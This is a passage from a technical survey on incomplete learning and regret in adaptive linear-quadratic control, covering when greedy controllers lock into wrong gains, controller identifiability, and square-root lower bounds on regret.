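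He then simulated 1,000 runs in which the true coefficients were 4 and -1. After 40 periods, the input was still more than 1 away from its best value in 2.3 per cent of the myopic runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for an optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.95. With a penalty of 0.3u² on the input, the shares were much higher, at 25.4 per cent for the myopic policy and 2.7 per cent for an optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.75. The penalty enlarges the set of self-reinforcing beliefs, much as the input penalty in the linear-quadratic problem creates false models with the wrong gain.

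Forty periods are too few to tell a permanent lock-in from a long delay. In one myopic run, the input stayed near 1.4 for almost 40 periods, although the best input was 4. After a few informative inputs, the decision maker learned quickly. Wieland points out that an outside observer might mistake such a shift for a change in the economy.

Earlier numerical work had suggested that experimentation hardly mattered. According to Wieland, Edward Prescott's 1972 study of a regression in which only the slope was unknown found that the myopic and optimal policies were nearly the same unless the slope was very uncertain. This is expected because any nonzero input is informative when only the slope is unknown. With two unknown coefficients, Wieland found large differences between the policies. In *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, MacRae (1972) solved an approximate version of the problem and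 found that taking account of learning can call for less experimentation.

### What an experiment costs

Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends partly on how its cost varies with its size. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) distinguishes several cases. With a short list of actions, as in the two-price shop, even the smallest experiment has a fixed cost. If the uninformative action lies at the edge of the allowed range, the cost typically grows in proportion to the distance from that action, and a decision maker who discounts the future heavily will keep choosing it.

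The crossing example belongs to neither case, since a price of 4 is in the middle of the range. At a belief of 1/2, a price that differs from 4 by x lowers expected revenue by Ax² per customer, where A = 0.15, and gives the seller's next belief a variance of 0.0026x². Both quantities are proportional to x², so making a small experiment smaller reduces the lost revenue and the learning by the same factor. Whether a small experiment is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the seller values later revenue.

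We can work out how patient he has to be. Let Bx² be the discounted value of the information from a price that differs from 4 by x. When the belief is close to 1/2, the myopic price differs from 4 by a small amount m. The optimal seller weighs the loss A(x - m)² against the gain Bx² and chooses x = Am/(A - B), which is further from 4 than the myopic price. B itself depends on how he will experiment later. Putting this choice back into the equation for the value of his business gives

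B(A - B) = [δ/(1 - δ)] A²/216.

The left side is at most A²/4, so the equation has a solution only if δ/(1 - δ) is at most 54, which means δ is at most 54/55, or about 0.982. Above this value, information is worth so much that charging 4 is no longer optimal at a belief of 1/2. Below it, small experiments are not worthwhile.

Whether it is rational to stop learning depends on how much information arrives before future revenue loses its value. With ten customers a week, a discount factor of 0.982 per customer amounts to 0.83 per week. To be justified in staying at a price of 4, the seller would have to value next week's revenue at least 17 per cent below this week's. Hardly any business discounts the future that steeply, so a seller in this shop who stopped learning would almost certainly be making a mistake. If he sold yachts and saw one customer every three months, the same discount factor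 per customer would amount to about 0.93 per year, and stopping might be reasonable.

McLennan showed in 1984, using methods specific to his example, that for suitable pairs of demand lines a seller who puts some weight on the future can stop learning under the optimal policy. Loertscher and McLennan extended the result to any finite number of models. They gave conditions under which the optimal policy changes smoothly as the discount factor rises from zero. Under these conditions, if a myopic decision maker can get stuck, a slightly patient one can too. In their account, beliefs can get stuck without a barrier. Near the critical belief, steps towards it and away from it are both proportional to the remaining distance, which can therefore shrink in the same way as the gap in Keskin and Zeevi's problem.

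When the discount factor is close to 1, the optimal policy in McLennan's example jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other instead of passing through it, as the myopic policy did with the S-shaped curves. Wieland found such a jump in his own two-line example at a discount factor of 0.75.

Loertscher and McLennan also explain why these traps may be less common than the crossing lines suggest. If the seller sees only whether a customer buys, a price is uninformative when two demand curves agree on a single probability. With three or more observable outcomes, the models would have to agree on several probabilities at the same price, which would usually be a coincidence. The exception is a price that law or custom has fixed for many years. Experience has already ruled out the models that predict the wrong outcomes at that price, and the remaining models all agree there, so the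 price has become nearly uninformative.

The shape of the payoff function also matters. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, analysed problems first without noise and then with it. They found that local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the decision maker eventually reaches the true maximum. An example without noise suggests why. If revenue changes smoothly with price, a seller can learn from a tiny price change whether revenue is rising or falling, with almost no loss of revenue. If revenue jumps at some distant price, small changes near the current price don't reveal the jump.

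### Ignoring information and declining to buy it

Papers on incomplete learning often cite Rothschild alongside the failures of certainty equivalence, but Keskin and Zeevi note that he asked a different question. A greedy controller stops learning because its rule gives information no value, and it would do so even if one low-cost experiment could greatly reduce its total cost. Rothschild's seller values information correctly and stops because more of it would cost him more than it is worth. In the crossing example, at a belief of 1/2, a myopic seller charges 4 whatever his discount factor, while a seller who optimises charges a different price if his discount factor is above 0.982.

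A more patient optimising seller is less likely to stop at the wrong price. In the two-price shop, he keeps charging 3 until the odds on weak demand reach some limit K to 1, and K grows without bound as δ approaches 1. If demand is strong and he starts from even odds, the chance that the odds on weak demand ever reach K to 1 is at most 1/K. His risk of stopping wrongly therefore falls towards zero, though it stays positive for every δ below 1.

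Without discounting, it is no longer defensible for the seller to stop learning if he cares only about his average revenue per customer over an infinite run. He could charge 3 to the 10th customer, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on, and charge everyone else the price that currently looks better. These trials take up a vanishing share of his customers, so they do not affect the average. But there are infinitely many of them, so he learns the state of demand with certainty. His average revenue is 2.5 if demand is strong and 2 if it is weak, the same as if he had known the state from the start. A policy with a positive probability of settling on the wrong price earns less.

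The standard linear-quadratic problem uses a long-run average cost, so it is not rational for a controller to stop learning at the wrong gain. As long as the system stays stable, a finite amount of experimentation adds nothing to the average, whereas keeping the wrong gain raises it. Unlike regret, however, the average can leave out losses from slow learning. A seller who waits for the 1,000th customer before his third experiment can still achieve the best long-run average, although he may have charged hundreds of people the wrong price in the meantime.

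## When does greedy control learn all it needs?

A greedy controller does not need to experiment if controlling the system well already produces the data that good control requires. This happens in some linear-quadratic problems, and regret then grows only like the logarithm of time or a power of that logarithm. Whether it happens depends largely on what the designer knows about A and B beforehand.

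### Knowing one of the two matrices

Suppose B is known but A is not. After each step, the controller can subtract the effect of its own input, which leaves x(t+1) - B u(t) = A x(t) + w(t). Estimating A from this equation requires variation only in the state, which the noise supplies at every step, whatever the gain. An error in the estimate of A can go undetected only if an error in the estimate of B cancels it, which cannot happen when B is known.

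Cassel and colleagues derived a regret bound from this fact. Their controller first warms up for a number of steps proportional to log T, using a gain that is known to be stabilising but may be far from optimal. It then alternates between estimating A and applying the greedy gain, in phases that each last four times as long as the one before. Four times as much data halves the estimation error, which cuts the excess cost per step to a quarter. The total excess cost is therefore about the same in each phase. After a warm-up of 1,000 steps, a run of a million steps has five phases. The number of phases and the excess cost of each both grow like log T, so the expected regret grows at most like log² T.

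A very bad estimate is rare, but it can still destabilise the system, and the cost of one such run might outweigh that of all the others in this average. The controller therefore switches back to the stabilising gain permanently if the state or the greedy gain exceeds a preset limit.

If the controller knows A instead of B, the equation becomes x(t+1) - A x(t) = B u(t) + w(t), and the inputs must vary for the controller to learn B. Since u = -Kx, noise reaches the inputs only through the gain K, which has one row for each input. If K has full row rank, meaning that no row is zero or a combination of the others, the noise moves every combination of inputs and the data reveal all of B. Otherwise, some combination of inputs stays at zero, and the controller never observes its effect. In a room with two heaters, K lacks full row rank even if the controller knows how fast the room loses heat.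 The state is a single temperature, so each row of K is a single number and one row must be a multiple of the other.

For known A and an optimal gain of full row rank, Cassel and colleagues again prove a bound of order log² T, but the controller has to experiment first, adding noise to its inputs during a warm-up that lasts until the estimated gain clearly has full row rank. If the best gain were zero, the warm-up would almost certainly last for the whole run, and the resulting regret would grow in proportion to T.

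Jedra and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, reduced both bounds to log T. For known B, this matches a lower bound that T. L. Lai proved in 1986, so no algorithm can improve on the rate. Jedra and Proutiere's controller can update its gain at every step, and it returns to the stabilising gain only temporarily. When A is known, it also checks how much its inputs have varied. If the sum of uu' over the first t steps is below √t in any direction, it uses the stabilising gain with added noise. This guards directly against lock-in, because an unused input fails the check. They prove that the expected number of steps under the stabilising gain is finite, so the controller eventually becomes purely greedy.

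A gain can satisfy the rank condition and still be too small for the controller to learn much. Suppose the controller knows that a = 0.9, and Q = R = 1. If b = 1, the best gain is 0.54, and after 10,000 steps under that gain the standard error of the estimate of b is about 0.017. If b = 0.01, the best gain is 0.047, and the standard error after the same number of steps is about 0.09, nine times b.

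### A gain that changes during the episode

When A and B are both unknown, data from a single fixed gain can identify only the closed-loop dynamics. But in an episode of fixed length, the optimal gain changes with the time remaining, and data from different gains can identify A and B separately. Basei and colleagues call this property self-exploration.

A scalar example in continuous time shows how greedy control can learn both parameters. Let dx = (ax + bu) dt + dW with a = 0 and b = 1, and let the cost be the integral of x² + u² over one unit of time. The optimal gain at time t is tanh(1 - t). It starts at 0.76, falls to 0.46 halfway through and reaches zero at the end, when too little time remains for a correction to reduce the total cost. Near the end of each episode the input is almost zero, so the state's behavior there reveals a. The early part reveals a - 0.76b, which together with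 a gives b.

With several inputs, self-exploration also requires B to have full column rank. The data cannot separate the effects of states and inputs if some fixed linear combination of them is always zero. The optimal input is u = -R^(-1)B'P(t)x, and P(t) falls to zero at the end of the episode, so the inputs vanish there too. Such a combination therefore cannot contain any states. It must consist of inputs alone, which is possible only if the columns of B are linearly dependent.

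That assumption fails in the two-heater room. The heaters' gains change during the episode, but always in the same ratio, so self-exploration can separate the effect of heating from the natural drift of the temperature, but not the effects of the two heaters from each other.

When B and its initial estimate both have full column rank, Basei and colleagues prove almost logarithmic regret, of order (ln M)(ln ln M) after M episodes, with probability as close to one as desired. If the constant factor is one, this is about 36 after a million episodes. The initial estimate need not be close to the truth, because even a poor time-varying gain produces data that identify the model. The controller only has to keep that gain for a long enough first batch of episodes, though how long depends on the unknown system.

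The theorem assumes that the controller acts and observes continuously. If it holds each input constant for a fixed interval τ, regret eventually grows in proportion to τ²M, because the controller never quite applies the optimal input and its estimates stay slightly biased. To keep regret logarithmic, the controller has to shorten the interval as it learns.

Longer episodes also weaken the effect. If the example's episode lasted 10 units of time, the gain would stay above 0.99 until fewer than 2.7 units remained, so for most of the episode the data would look as if they came from a fixed gain. In an endless episode the gain is constant, and self-exploration disappears.

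### Errors that leave the best gain unchanged

All these results ensure that the whole model can be learned from the data, which is more than control requires. An error that can't be detected from the data does no harm if the wrong model has the same optimal gain as the right one.

Let K be the optimal gain, and change B by ΔB and A by ΔB K, so that the change is invisible. The closed loop F stays the same, and so does P, the future cost under this gain. The gain is optimal if RK = B'PF, the matrix form of the earlier condition k = b'pf. After the change, the condition becomes RK = (B + ΔB)'PF. Both can hold only if

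ΔB'PF = 0.

From a state x, the controller predicts that the next state will be Fx, where the gradient of future cost is 2PFx. If ΔB'PF = 0, the controller's error about the inputs' effects lies only in directions where a small change in the next state would not change that cost, so correcting the error would bring no benefit.

Liu defines controller identifiability as the condition that moving the parameters in any invisible direction leaves the optimal gain unchanged to first order. If the designer already knows A and B except for a few parameters, only changes in those parameters count. Liu proves that when the condition holds, small invisible changes leave the gain exactly the same.

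Liu's example of a harmless and a harmful direction has two states and one input. The starting model is A = diag(0.6, 0) and B = [1; 0], so the input moves only the first state, and the second state is pure noise. With costs Q = diag(0.82, 1) and R = 1, P is the identity matrix, K = [0.3 0] and F = diag(0.3, 0).

In the harmless direction, the input also moves the second state with strength s, and the first state feeds into the second with strength 0.3s. The second state's next value therefore includes the sum 0.3s x1 + su. Under u = -0.3x1 this sum is zero, so the data do not depend on s. The optimal gain also stays at 0.3 for every s, because the second state's expected value is already zero and needs no correction.

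The harmful direction changes the first state's coefficients to 0.6 + 0.3s for the state and 1 + s for the input. The closed loop is still 0.3, because 0.6 + 0.3s - 0.3(1 + s) = 0.3. But the expected next value of the first state is not zero, so it is worth using more input when the input has a stronger effect. The derivative of the optimal gain with respect to s is ΔB'PF divided by R + B'PB, which is 0.3/2, or 0.15. At s = 0.1, the best gain is 0.314. A controller that stays at 0.3 has an excess cost of only about 0.0004σ² per step, but this adds up to about 440σ² over a million steps.

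Liu also gives an example of an input whose coefficient never matters. One part of the system is an ordinary scalar problem, z(t+1) = a z(t) + u1(t) + w1(t). The other part has no memory:

y(t+1) = b u2(t) + w2(t).

The present value of y has no influence on the next one, so the controller never has a deviation to correct. Any use of u2 only adds to the cost, so the best u2 is zero whatever b is. The controller therefore never learns b, but this doesn't increase its cost. In the two-heater room, by contrast, zero would be the best power for the second heater only if the controller's false estimate were true.

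### Three growth rates near a known model

Liu used controller identifiability to classify how fast regret must grow when the designer already has a good model. The true parameters lie within a distance proportional to T^(-1/4) of this nominal model, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, T^(-1/4) is about 0.03. Regret here means the regret of the best possible policy on the worst system within that distance.

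To be useful at this distance, learning must do better than a controller that keeps the nominal gain and never learns. That controller's gain is wrong by up to the order of T^(-1/4). The excess cost per step is proportional to the square of this error, so the total over the run is up to the order of √T. In the harmful direction above, with s = T^(-1/4), the total is about 0.05√T σ², or 49σ² for a million steps.

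- If the optimal gain does not respond to any of the unknown parameters, to first order, regret stays bounded. The controller can keep the nominal gain, whose error is then only of order T^(-1/2).
- If the optimal gain does respond to some parameter and controller identifiability holds, regret grows like log T.
- If controller identifiability fails, regret grows like √T, so for the worst system nearby, no policy improves on the growth rate of the nominal gain.

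The logarithmic rate comes from a modified form of greedy control that estimates only the visible part of the parameters and leaves the invisible part at its nominal value. Each phase is twice as long as the last and adds about the same regret, as in the scheme for known B. The controller doesn't require the noise distribution or the length of the run as input.

Liu tested this on the system with the harmless direction, after adding a second unknown parameter that is visible. In 30 runs of 16,384 steps, the total parameter error levelled off near 0.05, the size of the invisible part, while the error in the gain kept falling. In separate runs, 20 at each of several lengths, the mean loss grew roughly in proportion to log T. Along the harmful direction, the loss of the nominal gain grew in proportion to √T.

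Ignoring the invisible part is safe only near the nominal model. If the visible parameter differs from its nominal value by μ and the invisible one by ν, the gain in this system is wrong by about μν/4. That error is negligible when both are small, but it doesn't shrink over time. For a fixed distance r from the nominal model, Liu's upper bound on regret over T steps therefore contains a term proportional to Tr⁴. If the constant of proportionality is one and T is a million, this term is 0.8 for r = 0.03 but 100 for r = 0.1. The term disappears if there are no invisible directions, and also in the example with the memoryless part, where b has no effect on the gain anywhere.

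### Why an invertible A leaves no harmless errors

In both of Liu's examples, A is singular (it has no inverse). If the input penalty is positive definite, harmless invisible errors can exist only when A is singular.

This is because optimal control then never removes a deviation completely. Removing the last small part would bring almost no benefit but would still incur a penalty for effort. In matrix terms, F has the same rank as A. If A is invertible, so are F and PF, and ΔB'PF = 0 only if ΔB = 0. The matching change in A, ΔB K, is then zero too. Every invisible error that changes A or B is therefore harmful, and controller identifiability holds only if the data from optimal control identify both A and B. Polderman's theorem, that a greedy controller can settle on the right gain only by learning the true model, also requires an invertible A.

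More generally, Liu proves that at most m(n - rank A) independent invisible directions can be harmless, where n is the number of states and m the number of inputs. With no prior knowledge of A or B, there are nm invisible directions. They can all be harmless only if A = 0, in which case deviations vanish by themselves and the system needs no control. Some prior knowledge of A or B is therefore essential if R is positive definite.

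Many physical models have an invertible A. Sampling a continuous-time linear system at regular intervals always produces one, although pure delays and memoryless parts can make A singular. For most such systems, Liu's condition is not much of a relaxation.

### When some inputs cost nothing

Vignola and colleagues found that more errors can be harmless if R is allowed to be singular, so that the controller can use some inputs, or combinations of inputs, without penalty. Minimum variance control, where R = 0, is the extreme case.

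They restate controller identifiability in terms of cost. An invisible direction is harmless if a small error s in that direction adds nothing of order s² to the cost of the greedy gain on the true system. For positive definite R, this agrees with Liu's definition. The maximum number of harmless invisible directions becomes

m(n - rank A + dim ker R),

where dim ker R is the number of independent input combinations that cost nothing. In a scalar system with a nonzero a, the maximum is zero if r is positive and one if r = 0. That one direction is the common scaling of a and b, which earlier made the model (2, 2) harmless.

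The condition RK = B'PF shows why unpenalized inputs help. When R = 0, it becomes B'PF = 0, which means the controller moves the state until no further move in any direction its inputs can reach would lower the future cost. An error ΔB in the input matrix then does no harm if it stays within those directions, because ΔB = BM for some matrix M and so ΔB'PF = M'B'PF = 0.

For minimum variance control, knowing the range of B, the set of directions in which the inputs can push the state, is therefore enough. A and the strength of each input's effect can both be unknown. Conversely, if the range of B is unknown, controller identifiability fails whenever the columns of A and B together span the whole state space, which they always do when A is invertible.

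In the earlier aircraft model, with 12 states and 4 inputs, B has 48 entries, but the designer needs only 32 numbers to specify its four-dimensional range within the 12-dimensional state space. The other 16 remain unknown, and the invisible errors in them are all harmless. If a system has as many independent inputs as states, the range is the whole state space and the designer needs no prior knowledge about B.

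Vignola and colleagues also prove that greedy control has an expected regret of order log² T whenever controller identifiability holds at the true system. Their controller is given a stabilising gain, rough bounds on the size of the system and two other, more technical bounds. It adds noise to its inputs for a warm-up of order log T steps, then acts greedily. It has the same kind of permanent fallback as the controller of Cassel and colleagues.

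The warm-up only has to bring the estimate within a fixed distance of the truth, however long the run is. But it has to do so very reliably, because a failure can add regret proportional to T. Vignola and colleagues make the warm-up long enough to keep the probability of failure below 1/T², so that failures add only a bounded amount to the expected regret.

Once the estimate is close, controller identifiability guarantees that wrong gains produce wrong predictions. If the estimated model differs from the truth by ΔA and ΔB and has optimal gain K', then

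|K' - K| ≤ C |ΔA - ΔB K'|,

where C is a constant. The right side measures the error in the closed loop that the model predicts under its own gain. For a self-confirming model this error is zero, so K' must equal K. Close to the truth, then, every self-confirming model has the right gain. Faradonbeh and colleagues had earlier proved a log² T rate by assuming such an inequality for all models in a known set. Vignola and colleagues derive it from controller identifiability, but only near the true system.

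### Balancing a pole on a cart

Vignola and colleagues illustrate the range condition with a pole that a controller must balance upright on a moving cart. The four state variables are the cart's position, the pole's angle and their rates of change. The only input is a horizontal force on the cart.

In the linearised model, a push changes the velocity of the cart and the angular velocity of the pole, and B is proportional to [0; 0; 1; 1/ℓ], where ℓ is the pole's length. Measuring the pole is therefore enough to determine the range of B. The scale factor depends on the mass of the cart and the strength of the motor, which are harder to find out. In the simulation, ℓ = 0.5 and the scale factor is 1, so B = [0; 0; 1; 2]. The cost is the sum of the squared states, with no penalty on force.

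The experiment compared two learners over 700,000 steps, with 100 random seeds. One knew the range of B and estimated only the scale factor. The other estimated the last two entries of B separately, so it could get their ratio wrong. Both warmed up for 2,000 steps, a length chosen by hand because the values from the theorem are very conservative. At 0.05 seconds per step, the warm-up lasts 100 seconds and the whole run nearly ten hours.

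Regret grew slowly for the learner given the range, consistent with the log² T bound, and visibly faster for the learner without it. The limits that would have triggered a return to the stabilising gain were never reached. The simulation supports the theory for one system, but a finite run cannot distinguish log² T from every other slow rate. In practice, a single measurement, the length of the pole, can remove the controller's need for continued experiments.

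### What the controller needs at the start

The upright pole is unstable, so the learner needs a stabilising gain before it can begin. Cassel and colleagues, Jedra and Proutiere, and Vignola and colleagues all assume that the designer can supply one. Jedra and Proutiere's algorithm uses this gain only a finite number of times on average, and they leave open whether it could do without it. Liu's controller gets its first gain from a known nominal model, so its guarantee holds with the same constant for every system in a small neighbourhood of that model, whereas the log² T bound holds for any fixed system that satisfies controller identifiability, with a constant that depends on the system.

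A designer usually cannot check the condition in advance, because it depends on the true A and B. Prior knowledge guarantees it in some cases, such as when B is known, or when the range of B is known and inputs are not penalized. If the designer knows only A, the condition still depends on the unknown optimal gain.

Even when the condition holds, the constant in the bound can be very large. Jedra and Proutiere's bound for known A contains a factor that, for a scalar system, grows at least as fast as 1/K² as the gain K shrinks. In the earlier example with a = 0.9, reducing b from 1 to 0.01 multiplies this factor by about 130. The bound also contains the 9.5th power of the size of P, so it is useful for judging how regret grows but not how large it is. Vignola and colleagues show that, near a system where controller identifiability fails, no policy can have small regret on all the systems that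 satisfy it, so the growing constants are not just a weakness of their proof.

Controller identifiability does not protect a greedy controller from a bad initial estimate either. The scalar system with a = 0.9, known to the controller, and b = 1 satisfies the condition, but a greedy controller that starts with an estimate of zero for b never uses its input. The algorithms in the theorems avoid this outcome by adding noise. Cassel and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues add it during the warm-up, while Jedra and Proutiere add it whenever the inputs have varied too little.

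## What does hidden information cost even the best learner?

A greedy controller that settles on the wrong gain has linear regret, most of which it could avoid by experimenting. In some problems, however, experimenting also adds substantial regret. If data from optimal control lack information needed to determine the optimal gain, every learner, however it experiments, has regret of order √T or more on at least one nearby system. Growth of order √T is still slower than the linear growth of a stuck controller's regret.

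The bound has to cover several systems because a learner can be right by luck. A controller that always applies a gain of 0.618 has no regret on a system for which 0.618 is optimal, even though it has learned nothing. Ziemann and Sandberg therefore judge a learner by its worst regret over a small neighbourhood of systems with different optimal gains.

### Uninformative optimal policies

Ziemann and Sandberg (2021) assume that the controller knows A and that B depends linearly on some unknown parameters. They call the optimal policy uninformative if the parameters can change in a direction that alters the optimal gain but in which data from optimal control carry no Fisher information, however long the run. A controller that happened to be using the optimal policy could then never confirm from its own data that the policy is optimal.

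In the scalar system with a known non-zero a, this happens only at b = 0. The optimal input there is zero, so the data contain no information about b, even though any change in b would change the optimal gain. At any other value of b, the optimal gain is non-zero, so the noise in the state varies the input enough to reveal b eventually.

With two heaters and one temperature, the optimal policy is uninformative whatever the heaters' strengths. In the room with B = [0.5 0.2], the best powers are always in the ratio 5 to 2. If the first heater were stronger by 0.02 and the second weaker by 0.05, their combined effect at that ratio would be the same, so a controller could not detect the difference from the readings, but the best ratio would be 52 to 15. The square-root bound therefore applies even to a controller that knows exactly how fast the room loses heat.

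Controller identifiability fails when the optimal policy is uninformative. Liu later extended the bound to unknown A, and this extension is the square-root regime in his classification.

### Why low regret means little information

The proof by Ziemann and Sandberg begins by rewriting regret as a sum of squared control errors. Apart from a term that stays bounded, expected regret equals the sum over all steps of

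E[(u + Kx)'(R + B'PB)(u + Kx)],

where K is the true optimal gain, so u + Kx is the difference between the input applied and the best one. For the controller stuck at a gain of 0.5 in the scalar system with a = b = 1, this difference is 0.118x. The weight R + B'PB is 2.618 and the variance of x is 1.33σ², which gives 0.049σ² per step, the same excess cost as before.

The controller observes x before choosing u, so it only has to estimate K. If the variance of that estimate fell like 1/t, as it does with informative data, the sum would grow only like log T.

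The next step is to bound how much information a learner with low regret can have. Take the scalar system at b = 0, with r = σ = 1. The best input is zero, so an input u adds u² to the regret. It also adds u² to the Fisher information about b. The learner therefore gains exactly one unit of information per unit of regret, whatever inputs it chooses. Ziemann and Sandberg prove a general version: in the hidden directions, a policy's information exceeds that of the optimal policy by at most a constant times the policy's regret.

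This comparison is exact only at the uninformative system itself, because optimal control of nearby systems reveals a little information. The analysis therefore covers only systems within a distance proportional to T^(-1/4) of the uninformative one, where this extra information also adds up to no more than order √T.

The van Trees inequality then turns scarce information into control error. It is a Bayesian relative of the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits the accuracy of unbiased estimators. Suppose that θ is drawn from a smooth prior and that we want to estimate some function g(θ), here the optimal gain. For any estimator, biased or not,

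mean squared error ≥ (E g'(θ))² / (E I(θ) + J),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information in the data and J measures how sharply the prior is concentrated. A prior can enter a worst-case argument because the worst regret over a set of systems is at least as large as the average. Spreading the prior over a width of order T^(-1/4) makes J of order √T, so the prior gives away no more than the data do.

With all constants set to one, a learner that collects I units of information in total incurs a loss of I by collecting them. Its squared control error is at least 1/I at every step, which adds at least T/I over a run of T steps. The total loss is therefore at least I + T/I, which is smallest at I = √T, where it equals 2√T. In a run of a million steps, this minimum is 2,000, reached by collecting 1,000 units. Collecting only 100 units raises it to 10,100, because control errors then add 10,000. Collecting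 10,000 units also gives 10,100, because control errors add only 100 but collecting the information adds 10,000.

The argument also shows that when a learner has square-root regret, its information about visible directions can grow like T, but its information about hidden directions grows only like √T. Its errors then fall like T^(-1/2) in visible directions and T^(-1/4) in hidden ones. Wang and Janson found the same two rates for a greedy controller with fading noise.

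### Two systems that differ in one sign

Vignola and colleagues prove a square-root bound with explicit constants, using the two-state example in which the controller knows everything except θ. Written out, the system is

x1(t+1) = x2(t)/4 + θu(t) + w1(t),

x2(t+1) = u(t) + w2(t),

with unit noise, Q equal to the identity and an input penalty r that may be zero. The controller can use u to cancel part of the term x2/4 in the first state, but the same input pushes the second state away from zero. It should therefore minimise

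ru² + (x2/4 + θu)² + pu²,

where p, the future cost per unit of x2², is about 17/16. The best input is

u = -θx2/(4β), with β = r + θ² + p.

When θ is small, so is this input, because a weak effect on the first state justifies only a small disturbance of the second.

Suppose the controller knows that θ is either D or -D, with D = T^(-1/4)/2. For a million steps, D is about 0.016. The two systems require inputs of equal size and opposite sign, so the controller only has to learn the sign of θ.

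At each step, the two systems' predictions for x1 differ by 2Du. A near-optimal input u is of order D, so the difference is of order D² and provides information of order D⁴, which adds up to order TD⁴ over the whole run. Because D shrinks as T grows, keeping TD⁴ at 1/16, a longer run does not help. With r = 1, the constants make the information even smaller. After a full run under optimal control for one of the two systems, the best possible guess at the sign of θ would be right only about 51 per cent of the time.

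A controller that does not know the sign misses the best input by order D at a typical step. Over T steps, the squared errors add up to order TD², which is order √T.

Larger inputs would reveal the sign, but they are also errors that add to the regret. To cover every possible compromise between learning the sign and keeping the inputs small, Vignola and colleagues assume that the average regret over the two systems is below their bound and derive a contradiction. Regret that low would keep the inputs so small that a guess of the sign based on the entire record would be right at most 62.5 per cent of the time. The controller would then often push in the wrong direction, or not push at all, in at least one system. Noise keeps x2 more than 0.4 away from zero with probability above two thirds, so these mistakes would cause more regret than the assumption allows.

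The result is that for T of at least 10,000 and any r ≥ 0, every policy has expected regret of at least

0.00036 √T/(1 + r) - 2.4

for some θ between -0.05 and 0.05.

This establishes a growth rate but gives very little information about the loss in a run of ordinary length. With r = 0, the expression is negative until T reaches about 44 million. The constants come from a chain of cautious inequalities, so the true minimum loss is probably much larger.

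Removing the input penalty does not help, because the bound is largest at r = 0. An unpenalised input still disturbs the second state, which is itself penalised, so β stays above 1 and experiments still incur a penalty. Minimum variance control avoided this problem only when the designer knew the range of B. Here the input moves the state along the line through (θ, 1), so the range of B depends on the unknown θ.

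### A single unknown sign

Vignola and colleagues adapted their argument from Cassel and colleagues, who had proved a square-root bound for a system with only one state and one input. In their example a = 1/√5, Q = R = 1, and b is T^(-1/4)/2 or its negative. The learner may know a, the noise level and the size of b. It lacks only the sign of b, and for T of at least 12,000 its expected regret, averaged over the two signs, is still at least

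σ²√T/3100 - 4σ².

The proof divides learners by their expected sum of squared inputs. If this sum is above σ²√T/4, the inputs alone make the regret at least σ²√T/100 - 4σ². If it is below that, the two possible signs produce such similar data that, with probability at least 3/8, the learner uses the wrong sign or applies no input in at least half of all steps.

This explains why the log² T bound for known A has a rank condition. The gain in the example is non-zero but of order T^(-1/4), which shows that the constant in the bound must depend on the gain.

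### Why fast rates and slow rates are both correct

In the two-state example, controller identifiability holds at every θ except zero. The greedy algorithm of Vignola and colleagues therefore has regret of order log² T for each fixed non-zero θ. The square-root bound still holds for the family as a whole, even without θ = 0, because both systems in the proof have non-zero θ.

In the first result, θ stays fixed as T grows, whereas in the second, the choice of θ can depend on T, so the system can differ for longer runs.

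A controller that never uses its input loses θ²/(16β) per step. To learn the sign of θ, it needs a standard error no larger than |θ|, which requires squared inputs adding up to 1/θ². Each unit of squared input adds β to the loss, so learning the sign adds about β/θ² in total. The controller can choose whichever option loses less. The table gives the approximate loss that results for r = 0, leaving out the logarithmic loss from later refining the estimate of θ.

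| | T = 1 million | T = 100 million | T = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 | 150 | 430 | 430 |
| θ = 0.02 | 24 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| θ = 0.005 | 1.5 | 150 | 15,000 |

Along each row, the loss eventually stops growing, because at some point learning the sign once and for all becomes worthwhile. But the θ with the largest loss in each column gets smaller as the run gets longer. If θ could take any value, the largest loss in a column would be √T/4, which is 250, 2,500 and 25,000 for the three run lengths.

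The constant in the log² T bound must therefore grow without limit as θ approaches zero. The guarantee of a fast rate is useful mainly to a designer who can rule out small values of θ, since otherwise the run may end before the fast rate begins.

### When A and B are both unknown

The hard systems so far have all had some special feature, such as a nearly useless input or more inputs than states. No such feature is necessary when the controller knows neither A nor B. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, start from an ordinary system with optimal gain K and surround it with alternatives of the form

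(A + ΔK, B + Δ),

where Δ is a small matrix. Under the gain K, every alternative has the same closed loop as the original. These are the invisible directions that make self-confirming models possible, but now they limit every learner.

The scalar system with a = b = 1, for example, has a nearby alternative with a = 1.062 and b = 1.1. With a gain of 0.618, both systems keep 38.2 per cent of each deviation. But the best gain for the alternative is about 0.639. To do well on both systems, a learner must find out which one it has, and it can do so only by departing from the gain of 0.618.

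Simchowitz and Foster prove that for non-degenerate systems the optimal gain changes at least in proportion to Δ. A learner with low regret on all the alternatives could therefore recover Δ, but only by departing substantially from K. Balancing the regret from these departures against the accuracy they provide again gives √T regret.

The result settled a question about the best possible rate. In many simpler online learning problems, a logarithmic rate is possible if costs rise at least quadratically away from their minimum. According to Simchowitz and Foster, Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured that this problem also allows a logarithmic rate.

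With n states and m inputs, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

√(m²nT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound has a matching upper bound, which a greedy controller with added random noise achieves. For the aircraft model with 12 states and 4 inputs, the factor in front of √T is about 14. A fifth input would raise it by 25 per cent, and a thirteenth state by only 4 per cent.

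The number of hidden directions explains this formula. Ziemann and Sandberg's bound depends on the dimensions through the number of hidden directions that affect the gain, divided by √n. Ziemann and Sandberg (2022) show that all nm hidden directions affect the gain when A and B are both unknown and the optimal closed loop is invertible. Dividing nm by √n gives m√n, the same factor as in Simchowitz and Foster's bound. Prior knowledge lowers the bound to the extent that it removes hidden directions, but knowing parameters that the controller would learn anyway doesn't change the rate.

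### Systems that are hard to control

Two systems with the same dimensions can differ greatly in how much learning adds to the control cost. Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound weakens as P, the future cost of a deviation, grows, so it is least useful for the systems that are hardest to control. Ziemann and Sandberg obtain the same dependence on dimension with constants that behave better.

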